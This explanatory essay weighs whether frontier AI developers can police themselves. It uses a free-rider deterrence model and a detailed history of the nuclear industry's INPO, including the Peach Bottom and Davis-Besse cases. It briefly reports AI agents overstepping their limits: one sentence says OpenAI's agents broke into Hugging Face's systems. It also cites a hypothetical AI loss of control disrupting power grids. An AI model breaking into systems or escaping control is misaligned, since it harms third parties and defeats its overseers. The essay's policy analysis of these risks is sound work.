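# Can AI developers regulate themselves? The case for and against a nuclear-style industry body

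## Self-regulation and the incentive problem it must solve

In industry self-regulation, the firms in an industry fund and run a body that writes their rules, checks compliance and punishes violations. US nuclear operators founded such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. US stockbrokers have another, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In 2026, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began planning their own.

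OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed sources who said the three companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relayed its tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation and set out five principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) quoted his warning that no one should trust self-regulation by large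 technology companies "as a complete solution". Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

So the same companies proposed to regulate themselves and asked the government to regulate them. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a developer may judge a precaution worthwhile if all its rivals take it but ruinous if it acts alone. Such a developer has good reason to want a rule requiring the precaution, but little reason to take it before the rule exists. The dispute is over whether an industry body can provide that rule or only a government can.

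### Who writes the rules, who checks, who punishes

People use "self-regulation" for arrangements that differ a good deal. What separates them is who does each of three jobs.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voluntary commitment | Each firm, for itself or in a joint pledge | The firm, or an outsider it invites in | Nobody, apart from critics and customers |
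| Self-regulation | A body that the industry's firms fund and run | The industry body | The industry body |
| Supervised self-regulation | The industry body, with a public agency's approval | The industry body, under the agency's eye | The industry body, and the agency if the body fails to |
| Direct regulation by law | A legislature or agency | The agency, or assessors it licenses | The agency or the courts |

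For years AI developers had little beyond voluntary commitments. In November 2024, Amodei described these as a patchwork of voluntary, self-imposed guidelines, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) gave Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework as examples. Each company wrote its own document and could change it. The White House accord of September 2026 is a joint pledge, but it is also voluntary.

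The planned Standards Authority would be pure self-regulation. Its model is FINRA, the brokers' body, which is supervised self-regulation because the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule it. The plan as reported includes no equivalent supervisor. INPO does not fit neatly into one category, because nuclear plant operators run it while a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separately licenses and inspects the same plants.

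*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sets out a similar scale. The mildest option is voluntary standards and certification. The next is a supervisory authority that can name offenders publicly, fine them or shut them out of the market. The strictest is a licence, which a developer must obtain before it deploys a model, and perhaps before it trains one. A licence differs from a fine mostly in timing, because the developer must show its precautions beforehand rather than face a penalty after a breach.

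Anderljung and colleagues thought that self-regulation alone would "likely be insufficient" for frontier models, a judgement they made three years before there was a concrete industry body to examine. They also saw uses for it. Voluntary schemes build the tests, auditors and habits that a later law can draw on, while premature law can fix rules in place when the science is still changing. Since the 1980s, European product-safety law has set requirements and left technical standards to specify what meeting them involves. An industry body and a statute can therefore coexist, but it matters a great deal which of them has the power to punish.

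### What makes a promise credible

A promise is credible if the firm will still have an interest in keeping it when doing so becomes harder, or if others can force the firm to keep it. A sincere promise may not be credible. A chief executive can mean a safety pledge and still face, two years later, a board, investors and a rival's product launch that make it hard to keep.

A developer's motives are a separate question from whether its promises can be enforced, although critics often start with motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slower race while, by his account, winning it. A leader may well favor rules that preserve its lead. But a promise that rivals or a court can enforce binds the leader equally whatever its motives, while keeping an unenforceable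 promise depends on the leader's circumstances.

Amodei argues that safety promises can benefit the companies that make them, which he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and "almost without fail", he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice. He reports that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If this works as described, a developer that drops a precaution loses talent and sales, so the promise holds without an inspector. However, the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's hiring. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the mechanism but suspected that some candidates cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false picture of how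 much it matters. Outsiders can also reward only what they can see, so reputation probably does more for published policies than for the security of a training cluster.

Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 is better evidence, and it supports both sides. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a developer will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage on its own, without being forced to.

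Amodei wants a waiting period between the end of a model's training and its use in building more capable successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) pointed out that he proposed 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic planned to try 14 days on its own. The gap is roughly what one would expect from a company that thinks the whole industry should wait longer but would fall too far behind if it waited alone. There may be other reasons for it, since Amodei presented the voluntary measures as first steps.

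Companies may also weaken their promises when keeping them proves expensive. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with standing access to a developer's staff, systems and unreleased models, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi, the companies let evaluators in but did not give them the full employee-like access they had promised, because protecting intellectual property made it expensive and awkward. This is one commentator's reading, but if it is right, the promise could have weakened without anyone acting in bad faith.

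### Five developers and one precaution

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. The following example shows its structure with illustrative numbers, as nobody has measured the real ones.

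Suppose that each of five developers can take a precaution, such as extra weeks of security work before a training run. The precaution costs the developer that takes it 3 units. It also lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt all five through lost public trust, lost customers and hurried legislation, so it reduces expected losses by 2 units for every developer, including the one that took it. Shared losses of this kind are plausible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

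One developer's precaution brings the group 10 in savings for an outlay of 3, a net gain of 7. The developer that pays for it gets back only its own 2, and so loses 1. Its rivals' choices do not change this:

- If the other four all take the precaution, the fifth ends up with 7 by joining them (10 saved, 3 spent) and with 8 by staying out.
- If none of the others takes it, the fifth ends up with −1 by acting alone and with 0 by doing nothing.

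Each developer does better by skipping precautions, so none takes them, and each ends up with 0 when it could have had 7. A developer that gains from the others' precautions without paying for its own is a free rider. In this example all five would like to free ride, so there are no precautions for any of them to benefit from.

Now let the five set up a body that fines any developer for skipping the precaution. If its inspectors catch every breach, any fine above 1 changes the choice, because skipping saves a developer only 1. If they catch one breach in four, a developer that skips expects to pay only a quarter of the fine, and so the fine must exceed 4. Write *p* for the chance that inspectors catch a breach and *F* for the fine. The body then deters when

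*p* × *F* > 1

Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so an industry body needs both inspection and sanctions. If either is absent, the other deters nobody, however strong it is. Within limits, one can make up for weakness in the other, but a body whose heaviest penalty is only 2 has to catch more than half of all breaches. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because good conduct no longer fully protects a firm. If inspectors catch one breach in four but also wrongly fine one careful developer in ten, the fine has to rise to almost 7 to have the same effect.

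Several proposals for AI combine outside scrutiny with enforcement. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for qualified independent evaluators with real access to models and a government power to block dangerous deployments. Anderljung and colleagues observed that every enforcement measure depends on adequate information, and listed the powers that would supply it, including site visits, compulsory audits and a duty to report serious accidents. Good Morning America reported in June 2026 that Amodei's conditions for even a pause in development were that all the relevant players agree and that others can verify it.

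### Where the real problem is harder

In the example, the precaution always costs 3. For AI developers, much of the burden is lost time, and how much that hurts a developer depends on what its rivals do. If all five wait six weeks, nobody falls behind, but if only four wait, the fifth gains six weeks on the others. Following a common rule is therefore less of a burden than taking the same precaution alone. Breaking the rule is also more tempting, because the developer gains a lead as well as saving money, so the penalty has to cover both.

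The example also assumes that each precaution helps a little, whatever the other developers do. Two developers that bind only each other would each gain 1 (4 saved, 3 spent), and four would each gain 5, even with a free rider outside collecting 8. Amodei is more pessimistic, holding that a single company's defection puts the public at risk however carefully the rest behave. In the strictest version of his view, each developer saves 10 if all five take the precaution and nothing if even one does not. A developer that trusts the other four to take it would then do the same, since it would gain 7 instead of 0, and good inspection might be enough to create that trust. But one firm that does not care, or that stays outside the body, would wipe out the gain for everyone. AI is probably closer to the first case, because each developer adds its own chance of disaster and can reduce it by taking care.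 Partial membership would therefore still be worth having, though it might not be enough if the remaining risk is of a catastrophe.

A harder problem is that the calculations so far count only the developers' losses. Suppose a different precaution costs each developer 12, and each developer that takes it saves all five developers 2 apiece and the public 50. If all five take it, each spends 12 to save 10. A body that faithfully served its members would never require this precaution, even if its inspectors and fines perfectly enforced the weaker rules it did adopt. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported a related complaint about the large American developers from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. He wrote that the dispute is over who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect. This conflict between the industry's interests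 and the public's is the main argument for having a public agency approve an industry's rules even where the industry can enforce them.

Someone must first impose the fine, and under self-regulation the enforcer answers to the offender's competitors. Punishing an offender raises the same incentive problem as taking a precaution. Forcing a fifth developer to comply would save the other four 2 each, or 8 in total, but if one of them had to bring the case alone at a cost of 3, it would lose 1. A common body helps by splitting that cost, so each of the four pays 0.75. However, members may still not let the body act against one of their own, since each could be the next defendant, or they may use it to hobble a competitor.

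People who want an INPO for AI, enforcement by insurers, a FINRA-style authority or binding law all accept some version of this arithmetic. They disagree about two of its assumptions, that rivals will punish one another and that they can see enough of one another's work to know when they should.

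## How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

Nuclear plant operators set up INPO more than forty years ago, after an accident that better communication among them could probably have prevented. Its record since then is a long test of whether companies in one industry will inspect and discipline one another. Many of its inspectors are on loan from the companies it inspects, and those companies' chief executives sit on its board.

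### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but the valve then stuck open. An indicator in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. Unaware that the reactor was losing cooling water, they cut back the emergency supply that would have replaced it, and about half the core melted.

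Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about nuclear regulation but respects INPO's inspectors, points out that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. A shift supervisor there worked out what was happening and prevented any damage to the reactor, but nobody passed the lesson on to the other plants.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It reported in October 1979 and put more blame on people and organizations than on equipment. It recommended that the industry set its own safety standards, have independent evaluators check compliance, and systematically collect and share operating experience. The utilities founded INPO to do these things by the end of the year.

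Nuclear companies had a selfish reason to go along. After a second accident, the public was unlikely to distinguish a well-run company from a badly run one, and federal liability law made each operator pay towards the others' accidents. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," the chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal in 2010. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, takes its title from this shared risk and calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation". Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, according to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO now has 22 members.

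### Standards, visits and grades

INPO had about 305 permanent employees in January 2025, or about 375 including loaned staff. The loans typically last 18 to 24 months, and loaned staff make up about a third of the technical workforce. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry during 2025 for short assignments, such as a single plant visit. The borrowed staff know current practice and take what they learn back to their own plants. INPO's budget was $81.6 million in 2007, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Most of it came from dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. Headcount has barely changed since then, though the cost of employing people has certainly risen.

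The evaluators work from written "performance objectives and criteria", which INPO drafts with the industry. These cover 15 areas, including technical ones such as operations and maintenance, and plant-wide ones such as leadership. They are broad and often go beyond what federal rules require. For example, one objective in the papers on the Peach Bottom plant that its owner's president sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988) was that managers should monitor station activities to improve performance. The evaluators found that managers were not involved enough in day-to-day coaching, and told the plant to put them on the floor more often. Inspectors cannot settle a question like that with measurements or a checklist. They need experience of other plants, which is one reason INPO borrows so many people who have it.

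As of 2007, a team of 15 to 20 people evaluated each plant roughly every two years. The team included reactor operators and other specialists from rival plants, and a senior industry executive as an adviser. Evaluators still watch crews respond to simulated emergencies and, when possible, observe refuelling, start-ups and drills.

INPO changed its schedule of plant reviews in 2021. A plant now gets a full review under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, which the industry formed after the Chernobyl accident. These reviews have traditionally used 18 to 25 experts. Two years later, a smaller team visits, with four people or more if the plant's record warrants it. A plant in good standing may therefore see a full team only about once every four years. Since 2014, INPO staff have also tracked data from every plant between visits to spot early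 signs of decline. Each monitoring leader follows about six plants.

INPO ends each evaluation by grading the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5, which it defines as a level at which "the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced". The scale grew out of a judgment of each plant's overall performance, which INPO first gave chief executives at their annual workshop in 1983, along with other indicators. The utility's chief executive hears the grade at a closing meeting, often with subjective remarks that the evaluators leave out of the written report. The grades also affect what members pay for insurance.

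The chief executives of nuclear utilities meet several times a year. Claims Journal reported that they must attend the session on plant evaluations, where the heads of weak plants explain their problems to their peers and say how they will fix them. The others learn which plants are in trouble, though presumably without reading the full reports, because INPO keeps the details of each evaluation private even within the industry. The chairman of American Electric Power said that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units, and knew less about a pair of its coal units. The session probably works mainly by making it personally embarrassing for chief executives, who have many plants to think about, to neglect their nuclear ones.

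### Training, event reports and help

Training is the one area where INPO's work directly satisfies a federal rule. INPO's staff examine a plant's training programs, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. Each sitting of the board has five members drawn from a pool of 16 to 24, and three must come from outside the nuclear utilities, according to INPO's Jeff Place in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). The NRC nominates some of the pool and may watch the sittings. Accreditation lasts six years, and the board can put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

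The event reports are INPO's answer to the lesson that never left Davis-Besse. A plant sends INPO a first record of its most urgent events within six business days, and a complete record of routine ones within 90. Analysts then decide whether other plants need to know. They have four levels of report to choose from:

- Levels 1 and 2 contain recommendations, which every member must act on.
- Levels 3 and 4 notify members of events and trends, and contain no recommendations.

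Evaluators check on later visits whether a plant's response to the mandatory recommendations worked. INPO can also send teams to look at a single problem. In 2016, for example, its analysts noticed a rise in events caused by weak basic skills among reactor operators. INPO made more than 20 visits over the next two years to watch operators in training and at work, and it says the problem receded.

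INPO gives weak plants more help as well as more scrutiny. If a plant struggles with a maintenance task, INPO may bring in someone from a plant that does it well. INPO also puts each station in one of several monitoring categories, and a station in the most serious category generally needs a formal recovery plan. Just under 70 percent of stations were in the lightest category in January 2026, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. Plants can recover quickly. Arkansas Nuclear One improved from a reported grade of 3 to a 1 in two years, according to the electrical workers' union, IBEW. The union credited a better relationship between managers and workers, and described INPO mainly as the body that measured the change.

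### Peach Bottom and the limits of peer pressure

INPO does not fine its members, but relies on embarrassment, higher insurance premiums and the threat of stronger measures. INPO's chief executive first raises a problem with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with the member's board. INPO can also call the utility before INPO's own board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership, which would make it hard for the plant to get insurance. INPO reported in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member.

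The best-documented test of these sanctions came at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and partly owned. In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that performance was declining. They told the company's chief executive, James Everett, and its president, John Austin, that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later, they returned ahead of schedule and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Everett that standards at the station were "unacceptably low".

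In March 1986 the plant's operators mishandled its control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Pate met Everett and Austin privately to complain that the company had not trained its operators using reports of similar errors at other plants. That October INPO's evaluators saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators were sleeping on shift. The tip came from six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its control-room crews more professional. According to Pate, the engineers first told the company's managers what they had seen, and told the NRC when that achieved nothing.

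INPO had therefore identified the plant's poor supervision more than two years before the shutdown, but its grades and private warnings had not fixed the problem. There is also no sign in Pate's chronology that INPO's evaluators had caught the operators asleep, which would be difficult on a visit that the plant expects. The NRC had also been warning the company, and its chairman met Everett in November 1986. The difference in the end was that the NRC could close the plant.

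INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At Everett's request, it assembled five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told a special committee of the company's directors that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC but that its effects were unlikely to last, because management at headquarters had not changed. The NRC's commissioners were not satisfied, and they rejected the company's claim that the trouble lay mainly at the plant. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported a spokesman's remark that he had never heard the chairman give a stronger tongue-lashing. INPO evaluated the plant again that September and gave it another 5.

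By December the company was refusing to show INPO the records of an internal investigation into the sleeping. It gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organization had an inherent right to know the facts. INPO's reviewer found seven inches of interview notes but no written analysis. One person described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others mentioned video games and rubber-band fights. Lack of money does not seem to have caused these problems. A chronology by the campaign group TMIA cites a finding by the consumer organization Public Citizen that Peach Bottom had spent $400 million on repairs between 1981 and 1985, more than any other US nuclear plant.

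Pate then wrote a 12-page letter to the directors' committee, dated 11 January 1988 and marked private and confidential. He called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and held the corporate nuclear organization responsible. He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He enclosed copies for every director and asked Everett to show the letter to the plant's co-owners, the NRC's most senior officials and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the insurer that nuclear utilities jointly own. INPO normally keeps such findings confidential, but here it used the prospect of disclosure as a sanction.

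Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January. He said it raised "no new substantive issues", but he accepted full responsibility on management's behalf. Two weeks later, Everett promised his personal commitment in the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). Both men left the company that year, and the plant restarted in 1989.

When Pate sent his tough letter about Peach Bottom, the plant had been closed for nine months and could not reopen without the NRC's consent. The directors also had reason to heed INPO because its criticism would reach the regulator and the insurer. The case is therefore weaker evidence of INPO's own power than it is often taken to be. It is hard to know what the same letter would have achieved at a plant that was still running and making money, but INPO's earlier warnings under those conditions suggest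 it might not have achieved much. INPO's main contribution seems to have been to push for changes at headquarters that it feared the NRC might not insist on.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors run far better than they did when INPO began. The table combines figures INPO gave in 2007 with those in its chapter of the NRC report. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Its capability factor is the share of that full-power output it could have produced, regardless of demand. A scram is an emergency shutdown.

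| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Capacity factor of 63% at a typical plant | Median capacity factor above 91% | Median capability factor above 93% |
| Automatic scrams | Six a year at a typical plant | None in the year at most plants | Higher in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows for all scrams |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | One-seventh of the 1980s level | Near its all-time low |
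| Industrial accident rate | High | One-seventh of the 1980s level | Near its all-time low |

The gains are too large and too sustained to be luck. Recent progress on less serious events is harder to judge. INPO aims to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of worse ones, compared with 2021. In its chapter, dated January 2025, INPO called this goal challenging. A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true if the annual targets require only small reductions at first.

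It is unclear how much of the long improvement INPO caused. The NRC rewrote its requirements after Three Mile Island, and utilities were gaining experience with their reactors, many of which had only just opened. Later, deregulation of electricity markets gave some owners a stronger reason to keep their plants running. Devanney attributes much of the rise in capacity factors during the 1980s to demand catching up with an oversupply of power stations, though he also credits INPO with much of it.

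According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output, even where its purpose was safety. This supports the idea that INPO helped. But every operator joined at the start, so there is no similar group of American plants outside INPO to compare with the members, and no model can fully make up for that. Changes in federal rules also affected the same plants over the same years. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which can show how INPO changed what managers did but cannot measure the size of the effect.

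Most of these figures do not directly measure the risk of the accidents people fear. Scrams and output are useful signs of how well a plant is run, and there is enough data to track them. Large releases of radiation are so rare that we cannot precisely estimate their likelihood from four decades without one. A plant can also generate electricity without interruption while damage builds up unnoticed, as happened at a plant that INPO had been inspecting for two decades.

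### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity in the reactor vessel's head. Over several years, acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure.

INPO called this a defining moment for the industry and blamed a lack of attention to safety culture. It required every US plant to review the case with managers and supervisors, periodically assess its own respect for safety, and investigate any abnormal readings it could not readily explain. INPO's evaluators then checked each plant's response. In 2003 it also began sending specialist teams to look for this kind of corrosion. The industry was much better at spreading a lesson than it had been in 1977.

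As inspection, however, INPO's response to Davis-Besse came late. INPO dates notable leaks of this kind back to the early 1980s, and some of them had corroded parts of the cooling system. In its 2007 account, INPO describes how it responded to Davis-Besse but not how its evaluators had graded the plant beforehand. It does mention that no station had received a 5, the lowest grade, for more than a decade. Davis-Besse therefore cannot have had a 5 in the five years or so before the discovery, even though a vessel head with a hole in it surely meets INPO's definition of that grade.

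The NRC's inspectors also missed the corrosion, so the case does not show that a government agency would have done better. It does suggest that two sets of inspectors may not give twice the protection, because both can miss the same problem, particularly if each relies on the other to catch it.

### Secrecy, cost and control

INPO keeps its grades secret, so people outside the industry will struggle to find out whether they predict trouble. Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders and are expected to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that its inspectors depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who will talk less freely if their words might end up in a newspaper or a courtroom.

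The courts have largely protected this arrangement. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, Public Citizen's nuclear watchdog, used the Freedom of Information Act to request event reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC. The agency refused, and the case lasted until 1992, when the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled in the agency's favor. It held that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily if the company would not customarily release it to the public. This is awkward for self-regulation, because the public may see less of an industry's safety information when the industry volunteers it than when the law requires it.

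INPO is less secretive with the NRC. The agency uses operating data that INPO collects, and it can observe some evaluations if the members concerned agree. INPO has also encouraged plants to let the agency read their evaluation results on site. If INPO learns of a breach that federal rules require a plant to report, it will make sure the NRC is told. These arrangements counter the charge that INPO hides dangers from the government, but residents near a plant and independent researchers still have to trust what the two bodies say about each other.

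Some critics worry that the NRC has been too willing to trust the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The agency was willing to act against one operator that year, in the Peach Bottom shutdown, but the official's broader complaint was that it had given in to industry pressure when it did not have to.

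Devanney, by contrast, thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC but too expensive, because it is a monopoly controlled by the large utilities and nothing forces it to weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. He notes that INPO's chief executive never mentioned cost in 36 pages of testimony to Congress in 2019. Part of his argument rests on his view that the public greatly overestimates the harm from radiation, which many specialists would dispute, but his point about control does not depend on that view. INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies, and its advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders can only advise. On cost, Place argues that safe plants are cheaper to run, since recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million. That may justify many precautions, but not those that protect the public without saving the operator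 money.

### Newcomers and fewer inspections

Universal membership is now in doubt for the first time. Dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. Camacho reported in April 2026 that of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for such reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, possibly within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy would not commit to joining, and the other four did not reply or did not answer the question.

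The reluctance is far from universal. Eleven reactor vendors belong to INPO's supplier program, including TerraPower, the first advanced reactor company to join (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Many of the newcomers are years away from operating a reactor. The supplier program is also a lighter commitment than the full membership that existing operators hold, so joining it is weak evidence that a company would accept inspections and grades.

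One of their reasons is that INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors, and some of the new ones are tiny. Developers also want to protect their designs. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not experienced the gains in reliability that INPO brought to existing operators, and so are more likely to see it as red tape. INPO's founders had just seen a competitor's reactor melt down. A start-up with no reactor has less to lose from another company's accident than the established companies, which could lose a great deal from an accident at the start-up's plant. Place's warning that the whole industry is at risk unless it stays united is therefore most persuasive to companies that are already members.

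The NRC is cutting back its oversight at the direction of the White House. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended several of the changes, including a plan for fewer inspections at power plants, by pointing to the strength of the industry's safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This is a reasonable argument for the existing fleet, but fewer inspections give the NRC less chance to catch what INPO misses, and INPO now sends smaller teams on every other visit to the better plants. INPO would say that its constant monitoring of data makes up for this, but at Peach Bottom people had to be in the control room to notice that the operators were asleep.

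The argument is much weaker for companies that have not joined. An adviser to Aalo said the company needed to better understand how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors before committing fully to INPO's framework. If the NRC chooses light oversight because it expects the industry to police itself, companies like Aalo will have less reason to join.

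## The case for an INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at UC San Diego, wants the big AI companies to form an oversight consortium modeled on INPO. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the institution well and presumably approves of it. He wrote in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that self-regulation worked for nuclear power because the industry supplied the best experts.

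Other writers have made parts of the same case since 2024. Put together, it has five premises:

1. A disaster at one developer would damage all of them, so each has a reason to care how carefully the others work.
2. There are few frontier developers, so a body with a handful of members could cover most of the risk.
3. The people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.
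4. An industry body can revise its standards faster than a legislature can revise a law.
5. Rivals will share safety findings in confidence that they would not give to a regulator or publish.

The whole case depends on the premise of shared damage, because only that premise gives companies a motive to be strict. The other four premises are reasons to think an industry body could inspect AI developers well, but they would hold even if its members hoped it would find nothing.

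### One company's disaster

Victor recalls that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear meltdown, opened 12 days before the Three Mile Island accident and made the public's fear more vivid. There are also many films about AI disasters.

CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, also warns that a single large disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could undermine public trust in AI and stall innovation, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed nuclear power. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such an event an "AI Three Mile Island" and treats the damage to the industry's reputation as a collective action problem, because a careless developer's rivals would suffer much of it.

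In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article published by Live Science in October 2026, Bhardwaj writes that AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. Rees used the phrase about nuclear operators because each could suffer from another company's accident. Bhardwaj also applies it to how AI companies influence each other's behavior. When one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow, and when one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may take it as permission.

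Nuclear operators had much less of this second problem. Most American utilities in 1979 were monopolies in their own territories, so a plant that skimped on maintenance did not take customers from a careful one. INPO is therefore good evidence that companies will cooperate when they fear one another's accidents, but weaker evidence that they will when they are also competing. An industry body might be more useful to competing companies, since a common rule would remove the pressure to copy the most reckless of them, but it would also be harder to set up.

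Fear of shared damage also applies only to harms that the public would notice and blame on AI. Bhardwaj writes that a loss of control could shut down an electricity grid or a city's water system, or cause mass misdiagnosis in a health system. Either shutdown would be obvious within hours, but misdiagnosis might go unnoticed for years, and patients might well blame the hospital. Developers that care only about their common reputation have less reason to police one another over that kind of harm, even if it is just as serious.

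### Few companies, and the people inside them

The industry's concentration should make a consortium easier to form. Victor points out that a few companies control most of the frontier market and that the United States and China dominate it. He would start with the big companies working inside the United States and expand from there. But he also thinks calls for regulation will fail unless all the big players take part, and each company's refusal matters more in such a small group.

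The small number of frontier developers also makes peer review awkward. INPO can borrow evaluators from a distant utility that doesn't sell power to the same customers. An engineer lent by one frontier developer to another for an inspection would be examining a direct competitor, and would later return to their employer with what they had learned. Victor accepts that few companies will want to part with key employees or lose intellectual property.

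He would instead hire permanent reviewers. He argues that enough top engineers worry about keeping AI under control to staff a well-designed system if the salaries are good. Permanent reviewers would help protect trade secrets, but they would not take lessons back to an employer as INPO's loaned staff do. Their experience of building models would also soon be out of date, because the field changes every few months. They would need unusually good access to developers' staff to keep up.

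Victor warns that review by people who do not know what they are looking for "can be worse than nothing", presumably because it reassures everyone without finding the problems. This is a good argument for recruiting inspectors from the industry, but a weaker one for letting the industry control them, because a government agency could try to hire the same engineers and would face a similar problem with pay.

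Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, also want to use the companies' expertise and resources. They studied industry safety groups that they consider key to making aviation and nuclear power safer, and drew four lessons from each industry. From these they derived five recommendations for AI consortia and two for national regulators, intended to reduce the risks of AI without overburdening companies.

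Aviation helps the case because it means INPO is not the only success. But both industries had strong public regulators throughout, and airlines, like reactor operators, need a government licence to operate. Neither example shows how well a voluntary group would work if its members had no such regulator.

### Speed and confidence

An AI safety standard may go out of date within months. Victor expects the analysis of risks to keep changing as the technology does, and suggests that open-source models might need different treatment from closed ones. Trout points to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well, but by the time they do, it is too entrenched to control easily.

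Trout uses the dilemma to argue for insurance, since insurers can adjust their prices and conditions as they learn. The dilemma also supports an industry body for much the same reason. The body can issue a provisional standard, see how developers cope with it and revise it the following quarter, while a legislature may not return to the subject for years.

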